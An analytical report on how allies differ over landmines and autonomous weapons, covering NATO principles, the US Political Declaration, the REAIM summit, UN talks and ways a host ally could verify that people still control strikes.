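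American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with the president. Barack Obama gave up their use outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, and Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020. Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then agreed in 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. Every other NATO member belonged to the treaty banning these mines throughout those years, so their membership can't explain the reversals. Their membership may still have made the stricter policy more attractive to the presidents who chose it.

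Since then, several allies have moved towards the American position. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine claims to have "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say it can't do. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Finland was moving to restart landmine production at home.

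Pressure from allies doesn't seem to have been the main cause. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency of the Finnish decision, gives most weight to what the war in Ukraine had taught Finland about Russian strategy and tactics. It also mentions political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's population and economy. The withdrawals also show that a government can leave a treaty if it is frightened enough. This weakens one reason for expecting the stricter rule to prevail, which is that a government bound by a treaty can't loosen its rules.

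Sweden remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly, and FOI expects this to cause particular problems for Sweden's extensive defence cooperation with Finland. If a Swedish brigade took over a Finnish position, for example, its officers would need to know whether they could guard the minefield in front of it or carry mines forward for the Finns who stayed. Sweden could refuse to do either, but Finland's defence also protects Sweden. FOI thinks the allies will have to find solutions quickly. They seem more likely to define what Swedish soldiers may do near Finnish mines than to remove the mines.

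### Three allies on one network

When allies differ over mines and cluster bombs, they know which weapon they are arguing about, and somebody has to decide to use it. AI could remove the pause for that decision. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes three allies whose weapons and sensors share a network. One requires a person to authorise each attack. Another permits autonomous attacks inside an area approved beforehand. The third treats such attacks as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation.

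Imagine that each ally has a warship guarding the same convoy. The ships' sensors detect a small, fast boat six kilometres away, heading for the convoy at 20 metres a second. It will arrive in five minutes. The boat may contain explosives, or it may contain people who haven't noticed the convoy. The network works out which ship is best placed to fire, and what happens next depends on the approach the allies have chosen:

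| Ship best placed to fire | Strictest common rule | Separate national rules |
|---|---|---|
| Requires approval | Waits for an officer | Waits for an officer |
| Allows autonomous attack in a set area | Waits for an officer | Fires if the boat is inside the area |
| Treats the act as self-defence | Waits, if its government agrees that the rule covers self-defence | Fires once the boat seems to threaten the convoy |

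One boat is manageable under the strictest common rule. If an officer needs a minute to study the picture, four minutes remain. If ten boats come at once, the same officer can approve only five attacks before the rest arrive. More officers would help if they had enough screens and good enough information. The rule also has a gap, because the third ally may not think it is carrying out an "attack" at all. Because the partners disagree about the legal label, they would have to base the rule on things a sensor can measure, such as the boat's speed, distance and heading.

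Separate national rules avoid the queue. But if the network assigns each boat to the ship that can fire soonest, it will usually pass over the ship that has to wait for an officer's approval. Most shots will then follow the two looser rules, although no government decided that they should. The cautious ally's officers may approve every shot from their own ship while their partners' weapons fire at boats that the cautious ally's radar found.

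Oktenli names three parties that could be responsible after an attack: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors pointed it at the target, and the commander who set the network's threshold for attacking. The allies have not agreed in advance which of them is responsible. It may even be difficult to determine whose weapon fired. In research questions published by Air University, US Air Force planners ask what legally defines the "nationality" of an autonomous system.

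A red card, which lets a government veto a single strike, would be little use here. Suppose the cautious ally's representative needs ten minutes to look at the imagery and consult a lawyer, but the boat arrives in five. The representative could take the ship's weapons off the network before the convoy sails, but the partners' weapons could still use its radar. Disconnecting the radar too would prevent that, but all three ships, including the ally's own, would detect less. The government would have to choose between accepting a whole day of strikes it can't know about in advance and weakening its own defences.

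Appealing to the coalition commander doesn't solve this. As Oktenli points out, the network is fast because it leaves out the commander's deliberate decision. The commander can still decide beforehand what the network may do, but only if the three governments have already reached some agreement.

### Rules that software can read

Oktenli proposes that allies agree before deployment on whose rules apply. Each state would declare in machine-readable form when its systems may attack and when they need a person's approval. The shared system would follow the most restrictive declaration and record which one it applied. The allies would also rehearse handling their disagreements in exercises.

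Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a more detailed version for the Indo-Pacific. Each country writes a national authority profile, which lists the levels of autonomy it recognises, what each level permits and the legal basis for it. Software compares the profiles to find the "coalition floor", the most cautious level, which every participant can endorse. The software recalculates the floor when a country joins, leaves or changes its profile, or when a patrol turns into a battle.

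The network would also check that enough countries had agreed to an attack. Each country would hold its own cryptographic keys and sign the orders it supported. An attack on an unvetted kind of target could require every signature, so any country could veto it. For targets vetted beforehand, a majority might be enough. In the article's example of a patrol by American, Japanese, Indian and Australian vessels, two of the four signatures would be enough, so two governments might not see a particular attack before it happened.

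Finally, each country would keep its own secret log and give its partners a cryptographic fingerprint of the relevant entries. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the entries but would expose any later change to them. The log could settle which rule the network applied and who signed the order. Like any automatic log, it would not show why the officer signed.

Requiring governments to state their limits in a profile may be the most useful part of these proposals, though it is the least technical. The worst caveats in Afghanistan were the undeclared ones. If three navies compared profiles a month before sailing, they would discover that they disagree about fast boats and have time to discuss it.

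But some positions don't fit into a profile. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment," for instance, is deliberately flexible, and replacing it with a number would create a new policy. A government might fill in the form with something too vague for the software to compare, or with something much stricter than it needs.

Secrecy is another difficulty. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that an adversary could probe for provocations that one ally's machines would respond to and another's would not. The article also suggests that allies publish their profiles. Publication would reassure voters and partners, but it would also show the adversary these differences without any probing. NATO's caveats are classified, and governments would probably want their profiles classified too. A secret profile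 can still function inside the network, but outsiders could no longer check what their government had promised.

### Who would accept the strictest default

Geopolitical Monitor presents a default that binds every partner's weapons to the most cautious ally's profile as an automated form of NATO's caveats, which it says limit an operation's rules to what all members will accept. Zwanenburg describes caveats as having nearly the opposite effect, because members that can limit their own troops can accept a common plan as loose as the least constrained member wants. The default would therefore restrict that member much more than NATO usually has.

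The demand also grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each ally independently has a one in ten chance of insisting on human approval for a certain kind of attack. With three allies, the chance that at least one insists is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten it is 65%, and with all 32 members of NATO it is 97%. A few navies might accept the strictest default, but in a large alliance it would almost always impose the most cautious government's position on everyone.

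Cautious states have reason to like this default. A state with looser rules would have to weigh what it gives up against what the cautious partner brings, as in the model of bases and intelligence. Partners may accept a five-minute wait for human approval to keep a cautious ship with the only radar that can see over the horizon, but they may sail without one that only adds another gun. States with looser rules could also accept the default for coalition missions and fly others under national command, as the United States did with its separate schedule over Kosovo. Geopolitical Monitor's wording would allow that, since it only withholds the coalition's authorisation from attacks above the floor.

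The strongest ally has a self-interested reason to accept a strict default. Oktenli points out that if an ally's autonomous weapon fires on a Chinese vessel, the United States may be drawn into a crisis before anyone in Washington has heard about it. A government that would resist limits on its own weapons might therefore welcome limits on its allies' weapons, and those allies would presumably ask for the same protection in return. This shared interest is a better basis for a common rule than shared ethics, because even a permissive state has something to lose without one.

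Allies might be more willing to support a shared way to stop the weapons than a shared rule for starting them. Oktenli proposes a tested procedure that could halt any system in the force, whatever its nationality. The permissive allies could then still act quickly in most cases, and the cautious one could stop a weapon on its way to a boat that turned out to be harmless. Each ally would have to trust that no partner would stop its weapons at a bad moment, and that no enemy could learn how to stop them.

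### When waiting is dangerous

Suppose the threat were a missile instead of a boat, travelling at 300 metres a second. If the ships detected it 15 kilometres away, it would arrive in 50 seconds. An officer who needs a minute to review the screen would not finish before it hit, so a strict default could get the cautious ally's own sailors killed.

Geopolitical Monitor makes an exception for this, under which any single participant could authorise defence against a confirmed incoming threat and the strictest default would apply mainly to offensive attacks. In its example of Australia, Britain and the United States operating together, the allies could still intercept missiles and torpedoes automatically under the most cautious country's ceiling. The exception is sensible, but it relaxes the strict rule wherever speed matters most. The allies would also have to enforce its limits. If the text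 exempts "self-defence", the ally with the broadest idea of self-defence decides how much it covers, and the ally operating the third ship in the convoy already believes it covers the boat.

Broken radio links create the opposite problem. Geopolitical Monitor expects them to be normal at sea, and its proposal reduces the network's authority whenever it can't reach a participant whose agreement it needs. Weapons then revert to the most cautious level their standing orders allow until they receive fresh authorisation. This prevents a drone from acting on permission that its partners would have withdrawn. But it also gives an enemy a reason to jam the radios before attacking, because the coalition will be more hesitant. The allies could reduce this risk by agreeing that only missile defence continues during jamming.

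Allies would find it easiest to agree on an exception that depends on what the target might be. Something flying towards a warship at 300 metres a second is very unlikely to be carrying civilians. A fast boat might be, and someone would still have five minutes to check it.

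## What allies have agreed about military AI

Allies would need a common standard on military AI before they could write an exception for incoming missiles into it. A host can hold a guest to a standard only if the text applies to the guest, is specific enough for both to see when the guest has broken it, and gives the host some remedy. NATO members have adopted several texts since 2021, but the ones that cover the United States are vague and provide no remedy. The European Union refuses to fund certain autonomous weapons, but that condition doesn't apply to weapons that the Americans pay for themselves.

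### NATO's six principles

In October 2021, NATO's members adopted six Principles of Responsible Use as part of the alliance's first AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy commits NATO's own bodies and its members, including the United States, to follow these principles in any AI they develop or consider deploying, which covers weapons.

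Two of the principles concern human control. Under "responsibility and accountability", allies must use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and some person must be clearly responsible. Under "governability", a system must allow "appropriate human-machine interaction", and people must be able to respond, for example by switching it off, if it behaves in unintended ways. Neither principle requires a person to approve an attack.

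Suppose Norway flies a drone that needs an officer's approval before it attacks a launcher, while the United States flies one that searches a valley for two hours and attacks any launcher it recognises. If each government has tested its drone, named a responsible commander and kept a way to recall it, both seem to comply with the principles. A Norwegian general couldn't use the principles to demand that the American drone also require approval for each attack. The general would have a better case against a drone that nobody can recall, though the strategy mentions deactivation only as one example of what people might do.

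The strategy also lets members verify their own systems, so the United States can test its own drone and declare that it complies. The strategy has no complaints procedure and no penalties. A host country can still ask a visiting ally how a system meets each principle, and a government that has endorsed all six principles would find it awkward to refuse an answer.

In its later plan for autonomous systems, NATO calls the principles "a common baseline to assure trustworthiness and interoperability". A baseline is a minimum, so stricter members can keep their own rules. One of the plan's goals is for allies to deploy their systems together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy", which suggests NATO expects its members to keep different levels. NATO also promises to align the plan with guiding principles that states endorsed at the United Nations in 2019. In those principles,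 the states affirmed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which no ally disputes.

### The certification standard

NATO asked a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert, to turn these general principles into requirements an engineer can check. In February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard that would translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances". NATO (2023) expected the standard by the end of that year.

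There seems to have been no public announcement that the board finished a standard. When NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, it still said it needed to develop recommended practices for testing and certification, and it wanted to know more about which laboratories and skilled testers its members had. The board may have completed a standard without publishing it, but a host government's parliament couldn't cite it without having seen it.

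The standard would not bind member states. The board's founding terms require NATO's own bodies to comply with it "once issued", but let members choose whether to use the board's tools. Nearly all the alliance's weapons belong to its members, so the United States, for example, could bring an uncertified drone to a Norwegian base without breaking any NATO rule.

It is also meant to be a process standard, certifying how a developer worked. A company could earn a certificate for a drone that attacks without human approval by assessing the risks, recording its training data, testing the software in bad weather and getting the right signatures. The certificate would be useful evidence of reliability, but it would give a host very little evidence about whether people make the decisions. Under its founding terms, the board must also avoid slowing the adoption of AI unnecessarily, so it has little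 room to make the standard demanding.

Norway could still give a voluntary standard some force by requiring a certificate from any drone that uses its runways. The two sides already have a starting point. The Pentagon's director of responsible AI told a conference that his team and NATO had adapted an American toolkit to the alliance's principles, according to Breaking Defense. The NATO version isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes any question about human approval.

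### The Political Declaration

The United States also launched its own agreement, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is open to states outside NATO. By late 2024, close to 60 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures. States should carry out legal reviews or take similar steps, and senior officials should oversee systems whose use could have serious consequences. People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. States should test systems throughout their lives and be able to disengage or deactivate them.

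The declaration is more detailed than NATO's list, and its part on training addresses a real danger. An officer who approves every match within two seconds satisfies a rule that requires approval, but probably not one that requires an informed judgement. The declaration asks personnel to exercise "appropriate care", but it never requires a person to approve an attack or uses the words "human control".

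The measure on transparency would disappoint a host country most. Data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit by a state's own "relevant defense personnel", so a German officer at Ramstein gains no right to read the American files. The endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

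The declaration has no enforcement body and no withdrawal procedure, so a government can simply stop applying it. American policy has moved away from the declaration's spirit. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left out the department's ethical principles. In June, President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the Pentagon was setting near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

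None of these steps clearly breaks the declaration. A military can buy autonomous weapons quickly and still test them well. An ally that suspected poor testing would have to prove it from test records, which the Pentagon has never agreed to share with allies.

### The summit in A Coruña

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), comes closer to what a wary ally would want. It calls for audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command, and recommends writing procedures for AI into rules of engagement "where relevant". It also recommends that states share information about their oversight and their methods of legal review, where national security allows.

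The document says decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it. How much human involvement is needed depends on the context, the system's function and technical characteristics, and human factors such as training and fatigue. An officer may be a less effective safeguard in the tenth hour of a shift than in the first. The document leaves each state to decide how to account for these factors, and it only "invites" states to follow any of these provisions.

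Even so, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that just 35 of the 85 countries at the summit had endorsed the document, and that the United States and China had not. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reported that the United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits and China had endorsed the first, so this was the first REAIM document that neither country endorsed.

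Other people at the summit offered explanations. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European fears that the United States might annex Greenland. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised the organisers, thought some governments were uncomfortable because this text was more concrete than its predecessors. If she is right, states were willing to endorse principles only when doing so required little of them.

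The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones who have them. Rewards from allies could in theory change those incentives, but only if the allies made their help depend on the limits, and no government at A Coruña promised to do so.

Ten more countries endorsed the document later. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, including 24 of NATO's 32 members. The United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia are missing. Poland and the Baltic states are among the allies most exposed to a Russian attack and most reliant on American protection, and all four have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their absence fits the idea that frightened allies are the least selective about weapons,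 but Finland and Norway also border Russia and they endorsed the text. The late endorsements suggest that some of the missing governments may just be slow.

No one is responsible for asking the 45 what they have done since. REAIM's expert commission had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue, but RSIS notes that the summit left it out.

### What governments mean by human control

National policies are more specific than these joint texts. Most allied governments insist that people must stay in control of weapons, but few of them mean that a person must approve each target.

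| Government | Stated position | May a weapon pick a target that nobody has approved individually? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Directive 3000.09, 2023) | Yes, in most cases after a review by senior officials |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (policy statement, 2022) | Yes, if people have set suitable limits |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons, but partial autonomy under human command (defence ethics committee, 2021) | Yes, within the commander's limits |
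| Netherlands | "Meaningful human control" (government position since the 2010s) | Yes, if people planned the attack properly |
| Germany | No lethal weapons completely outside human control (coalition agreement, 2021) | Unclear, because it depends on "completely" |
| Japan | No fully autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement (defence ministry guidelines, 2025) | Unclear, because it depends on "involvement" |

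The American directive relies mainly on procedure. Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is close to the missile exception that cautious allies might accept. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. American diplomats have explained for years that "human judgment" can take place when engineers design the weapon, when testers decide where it is safe to use, and when a commander decides to launch it, and that it doesn't require a person at the controls.

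Similarly, Britain's 2022 policy statement accepts human control either through real-time supervision or through limits that people set before launch. This is in tension with the British doctrine described by Articles of War, under which a person actively confirms an autonomous strike on an urgent target. An American officer could therefore get two different answers about what Britain requires.

The Dutch phrase, as the government interprets it, requires less than some American procedures would, although it sounds like the strictest of the six. In 2015 the government's advisers placed the human in a "wider loop", and the government accepted their view. Under this standard, people must decide to use the weapon knowing what kind of target it will attack and what harm it may do to civilians, but they need not be able to stop it once it is in the air.

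The valley drone, which is limited to two hours and a list of launchers, might meet the American, British, French and Dutch standards. Germany could probably accept it too, since people drew the boundary. These governments' positions are closer than their different wordings suggest.

Allies could still disagree about the next drone. If its search covered an entire province for two weeks, an American commander might consider that appropriate in an empty desert. A Dutch lawyer might object that nobody can foresee the harm to civilians over so long a period, and a British lawyer might find the limits too loose to count as human involvement. None of the six positions sets a maximum area or time, so every government could sincerely report that it was following its own policy. Agreeing on limits in hours and square kilometres for each kind of terrain would help a coalition much more than agreeing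 on another general term such as "appropriate".

A partner that relies on national policy also has to expect changes. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, an internal order, without asking an ally. By July 2026, the Pentagon was adding AI to more weapons while people still disagreed about what the directive's terms meant, including "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the department's definitions. If a new definition moved the valley drone into a category that needs no senior review, the Norwegian base would be hosting the same machine under weaker safeguards.

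### The United Nations talks

The most detailed shared text is a report that a United Nations group of government experts adopted on 4 September 2026, after meeting for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so the United States, Russia and China could each have blocked the report.

The report contains elements for a possible future agreement, including a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the final day that the description applies to systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. Under his interpretation, it covers a weapon that is given a category of target, such as missile launchers, and chooses which ones to attack, but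 not a missile sent against a particular formation that officers have picked out.

On that reading, the valley drone is an autonomous weapon, and it seems to remain one even when its crew has turned off the autonomous mode. Allies who have argued for years about definitions could use this description in their own agreements, though it is provisional and states may revise it.

The elements also require human control and judgement. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to Britain's wording. But Turkey, a NATO member, put a narrow interpretation on record before the group adopted the report. It said the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of an attack. It considers autonomous functions, such as self-protection, acceptable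 within limits that a person authorised beforehand. It also didn't want the report read as an obligation to share source code or training data, which an inspector from a host country might well want to see.

Russia's position is similar. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that human control is important and that each state should decide what form it takes. A requirement that both NATO members and Russia can endorse is unlikely to be strict enough to reassure a doubtful ally.

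The text lost some of its stricter provisions during drafting. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC considered the group's July draft report good enough to start negotiations but regretted that it didn't prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. States had also removed a rule limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC wanted that rule because other objects can stop being military targets before the weapon finds them. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning might carry schoolchildren later that day. Austria complained that a few delegations had then forced through further deletions and changes in the final week.

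In November, the convention's members met to decide what to do with the report. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

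Supporters of a treaty disagree about how bad the mandate is. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, which called it a significant step because states will now begin drafting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The Swiss have a point about the drafting, since earlier mandates only asked experts to discuss and formulate elements. But a draft due in 2028 won't help an ally deciding in 2026 whether to open a base.

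NATO's members were not united behind the stronger proposal either. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names seven countries that proposed launching negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Of these, only Belgium belongs to NATO. Other members may have supported the idea without sponsoring it. France, Germany and the Netherlands had joined an earlier proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

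Consensus also lets Russia veto whatever the convention produces. Without waiting for the convention, allies could fill in the numbers missing from the September elements and adopt the result among themselves. Or they could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other states did for landmines and cluster bombs, though the United States would probably stay out again.

### Money with conditions attached

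A government that can't punish a partner for breaking a standard may still be able to pay for compliance. NATO does this only loosely. In the revised strategy, it hopes its technology accelerator and innovation fund will encourage companies to build AI that follows the six principles.

The European Union created the European Defence Fund in 2021, with almost €8 billion to spend by 2027, to help European companies and governments develop weapons together. The fund's founding regulation denies money to lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over choosing targets and deciding to attack when the strikes are against people. This denial of funding is a more definite consequence than anything in the NATO or United Nations texts.

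The test requires only that a system make human control possible, so a drone with an approval mode might qualify even if the country that buys it leaves the mode off. The rule covers strikes against humans, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to a drone that attacks only vehicles, although vehicles usually have people in them. The regulation also allows defensive countermeasures and early warning. After the grant ends, each government decides how to use what it has bought.

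The condition also puts little pressure on the United States. The fund is mainly for companies based in the European Union and Norway, and it restricts those under foreign control, so American manufacturers can expect little from it. Meanwhile, their largest customer, the Pentagon, wants AI companies to permit every lawful use.

The fund could still make constraints more common among European allies by making them cheaper. Adding human approval to a finished drone requires new software, new radio links and more testing. If a grant has already paid for these during development, a government that later wants to fly the drone from a neighbour that requires human approval only has to turn on the approval mode and train its crews.

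## How an ally could check that people remain in control

Allies can reward a constraint only if they can tell that it exists and that people take it seriously. A crew can turn on a drone's approval mode in a moment, but an ally watching the drone take off can't see whether they have. Even with the mode on, an officer may approve every match within two seconds.

### What a host would need to know

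By a demanding standard, people control an attack if somebody approved it, understood what they were approving, had time to refuse, and could still stop it. Some allies would not insist on the last condition. The Netherlands, for example, accepts weapons that nobody can recall. An ally can use a record of the approval to confirm the first condition, but not the others.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge but has no time to work out what is happening, and takes the blame for a badly designed system. An officer with five seconds to judge a target match is in much the same position.

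People can also exercise control in advance. A commander who approves a drone's two-hour search of a valley the day before has more time to think than an officer watching a screen, but knows less about what the drone will find. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that people make as many decisions as possible beforehand and remain able to change them at the last minute.

Control in advance is easier for a host to check in one respect, because there is a single decision and probably a written order that a lawyer can read. But the host also has to find out whether the commander's information was still correct when the drone attacked, since a market, for example, may have opened in the valley that morning.

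### Six ways to check

The checks that show a host more also tend to reveal more of what its partner wants to keep secret:

| Check | What it can show | What it reveals | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurance | The partner has promised human control | Almost nothing | The promise stands, true or not |
| Exchanged weapons review | Lawyers found the design lawful, perhaps with limits on its use | The limits, which hint at what the sensors can't do | A significant change needs a new review |
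| Shared test results | People understood and stopped the system during tests | Error rates and what causes the errors | Covers only the tested version |
| Joint trial | The same, in front of the ally's own staff | Performance and some tactics | Covers only the version in the trial |
| Partner officer in the operations room | How long people really take, and whether they ever refuse | Targets, sources and tactics | Still works, though the officer may not notice what changed |
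| Tamper-evident records open to inspection | Who approved what, when, and with which information on the screen | Potentially all of the above, for every attack | Still works if the new version records the same things |

Even a written assurance can protect a host legally. Germany's constitutional court relied partly on Israel's assurances when it refused to hear the case about tank gearboxes. But a sincere assurance can still be wrong, because a defence ministry may believe that its officers study every match while a tired crew approves them in batches.

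Legal reviews and test results go out of date. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon stops recognising the tanks. The soldiers might need an update within hours. Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds and a central office has to review the weapon again. According to the article, this office probably could not keep up, and it suggests that lawyers in field units carry out the first review. That would help the Army, but a host that had read the original opinion would have to keep track of many local ones.

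An ally that insisted on examining every update would cause delays. Articles of War describes a hypothetical update that waits for weeks in a European export office while lawyers trace where the new training data came from. It suggests shared tools that read the autonomy settings on each country's fleet, so inspectors might confirm that the approval mode was on without seeing the code. Inspectors could also compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the drone's software with that of the version they had seen tested, though neither check would assess the people using the drone.

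### Joint trials

An ally can see the system work firsthand in a joint trial. AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has held several trials of uncrewed naval systems. In July 2026, the three navies tested personnel and underwater technology in Exercise Lanternfish (Naval Today, *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech*, 2026). In October, they tested autonomous and crewed systems together off Southern California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026).

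On 13 September, the uncrewed British submarine Excalibur launched an inert American torpedo in a trial in Scotland. Rafidiarimanda (2026) explains in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that the main aim was to prove the interface between the weapon and the vehicle. A trial with that aim shows an ally that the torpedo leaves the submarine when it should. To test human control, the partners would have to show an officer a false target and see whether the officer rejects it, or order an attack and then try to cancel it.

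Two British products at the California trial affect whether anyone could call off an armed underwater vehicle. One is software that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from headquarters. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports the developer's claim that this makes the vehicles more reliable where communications are poor or an enemy blocks them. An order to stop is also least likely to arrive in those conditions. The other predicts how well underwater communications will work in a particular area. Its makers present it as a planning tool, but allies could also use its predictions to keep armed vehicles where a stop order can reach them.

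Allies could add such tests to exercises they already hold. During a large exercise in Japan, for instance, Australia, Japan and the United States demonstrated that their autonomous maritime systems could work together, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026). But officers in a trial know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and they usually have fewer targets to look at than in a war.

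### Watching real decisions

A partner officer in the operations room sees people decide under real pressure. In a large campaign, the officer can't follow every attack but can check a random sample. If reviewers approve one target in 20 without really looking at it, and the officer examines 60 approvals at random, the chance of finding at least one such approval is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The officer has to choose the sample, because the reviewers' own side could pick its best work. Even then, reviewers may take more care when a foreigner is watching.

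Many governments would refuse to let an allied observer into the operations room, because the observer would learn how the force found its targets and how it plans to attack them. Over Kosovo, the United States kept its stealth aircraft on a separate schedule even from allies fighting beside it.

An ally could use records to check attacks that its visitors don't see. Besides a signature, a useful log would show how long the target was on the screen, whether the officer opened the imagery, how old the imagery was, and which warnings the officer dismissed. The shared fingerprints that Geopolitical Monitor proposes would reveal later changes to these entries, but not entries that were false from the start or attacks planned outside the system.

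A host might learn quite a lot from totals alone, such as how many matches the officers rejected, how long they typically took, and how many warnings they dismissed. If tests had found that 5% of matches were wrong, officers who reviewed 1,000 matches should have rejected roughly 50. If they rejected none, the host would have good reason to doubt that they were reviewing anything. The partner could share totals without revealing much about its sources or tactics, but an inspector would still have to check some totals against the full log to make sure the partner hadn't invented them.

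### Explaining a partner's software

An officer can't understand an attack without some idea of why the software recommended it, which is harder to know when another country built the software. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, has described two allies that train separate AI models on different images and send the same commander contradictory reports. According to Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, he warned that without common rules for documenting and evaluating the models, the commander may have no clear basis for choosing between the reports.

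The US Army Research Laboratory and the British defence ministry paid for research on this problem through a joint programme called DAIS ITA. Its researchers wanted people in a hastily assembled coalition team to trust a partner's AI as much as it deserved, and no more. *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes a city map that shows cameras and microphones. The user can display each sensor's type or the flag of the country that owns it. When the software detects an event, it marks the location in a colour that shows its confidence that something important is happening, from red for high to yellow for low.

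The user can then ask for an explanation. In one example, the software detects a shooting in a video and highlights the gunman rather than a man walking past. It also works out whether the picture or the sound mattered more, and at which moments. Another part of the system combines events from several sensors into a larger event and shows the rules it used to connect them.

Barrett-Powell and colleagues ran two demonstrations on the platform using sensor recordings from live exercises, which showed that the parts worked together. Experiments with people were still being planned, so the team had not yet tested whether an American officer with a British explanation makes better decisions than one without it.

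An explanation of this kind helps when the software has used the wrong part of a picture. If it has highlighted a fuel lorry's shadow instead of a launcher, an officer can see the mistake. The explanation helps much less when the picture is five years old, unless the system also displays the date. A host also can't treat an explanation as proof of understanding, since an officer in a hurry can ignore it.

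### What tests with people can measure

Armed forces can test software on thousands of images overnight, but they can't test officers at that scale. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, a summary of a session at the REAIM summit in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say that tests of most systems can realistically include only tens of participants. They also say that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that militaries generally don't test effectively whether people do so.

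A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose one program is right 95% of the time, but its display is confusing and officers catch only one in five of its errors, so four wrong matches in every 100 get through. A second program is right only 90% of the time, but officers catch four in five of its errors, so only two get through. An ally that compared only the programs' accuracy would pick the first, which is more dangerous. Officers can also overrule the software when it is right. If they wrongly reject 3% of the second program's correct matches, this adds 2.7 mistakes per 100, though these are missed targets rather than attacks on the wrong ones.

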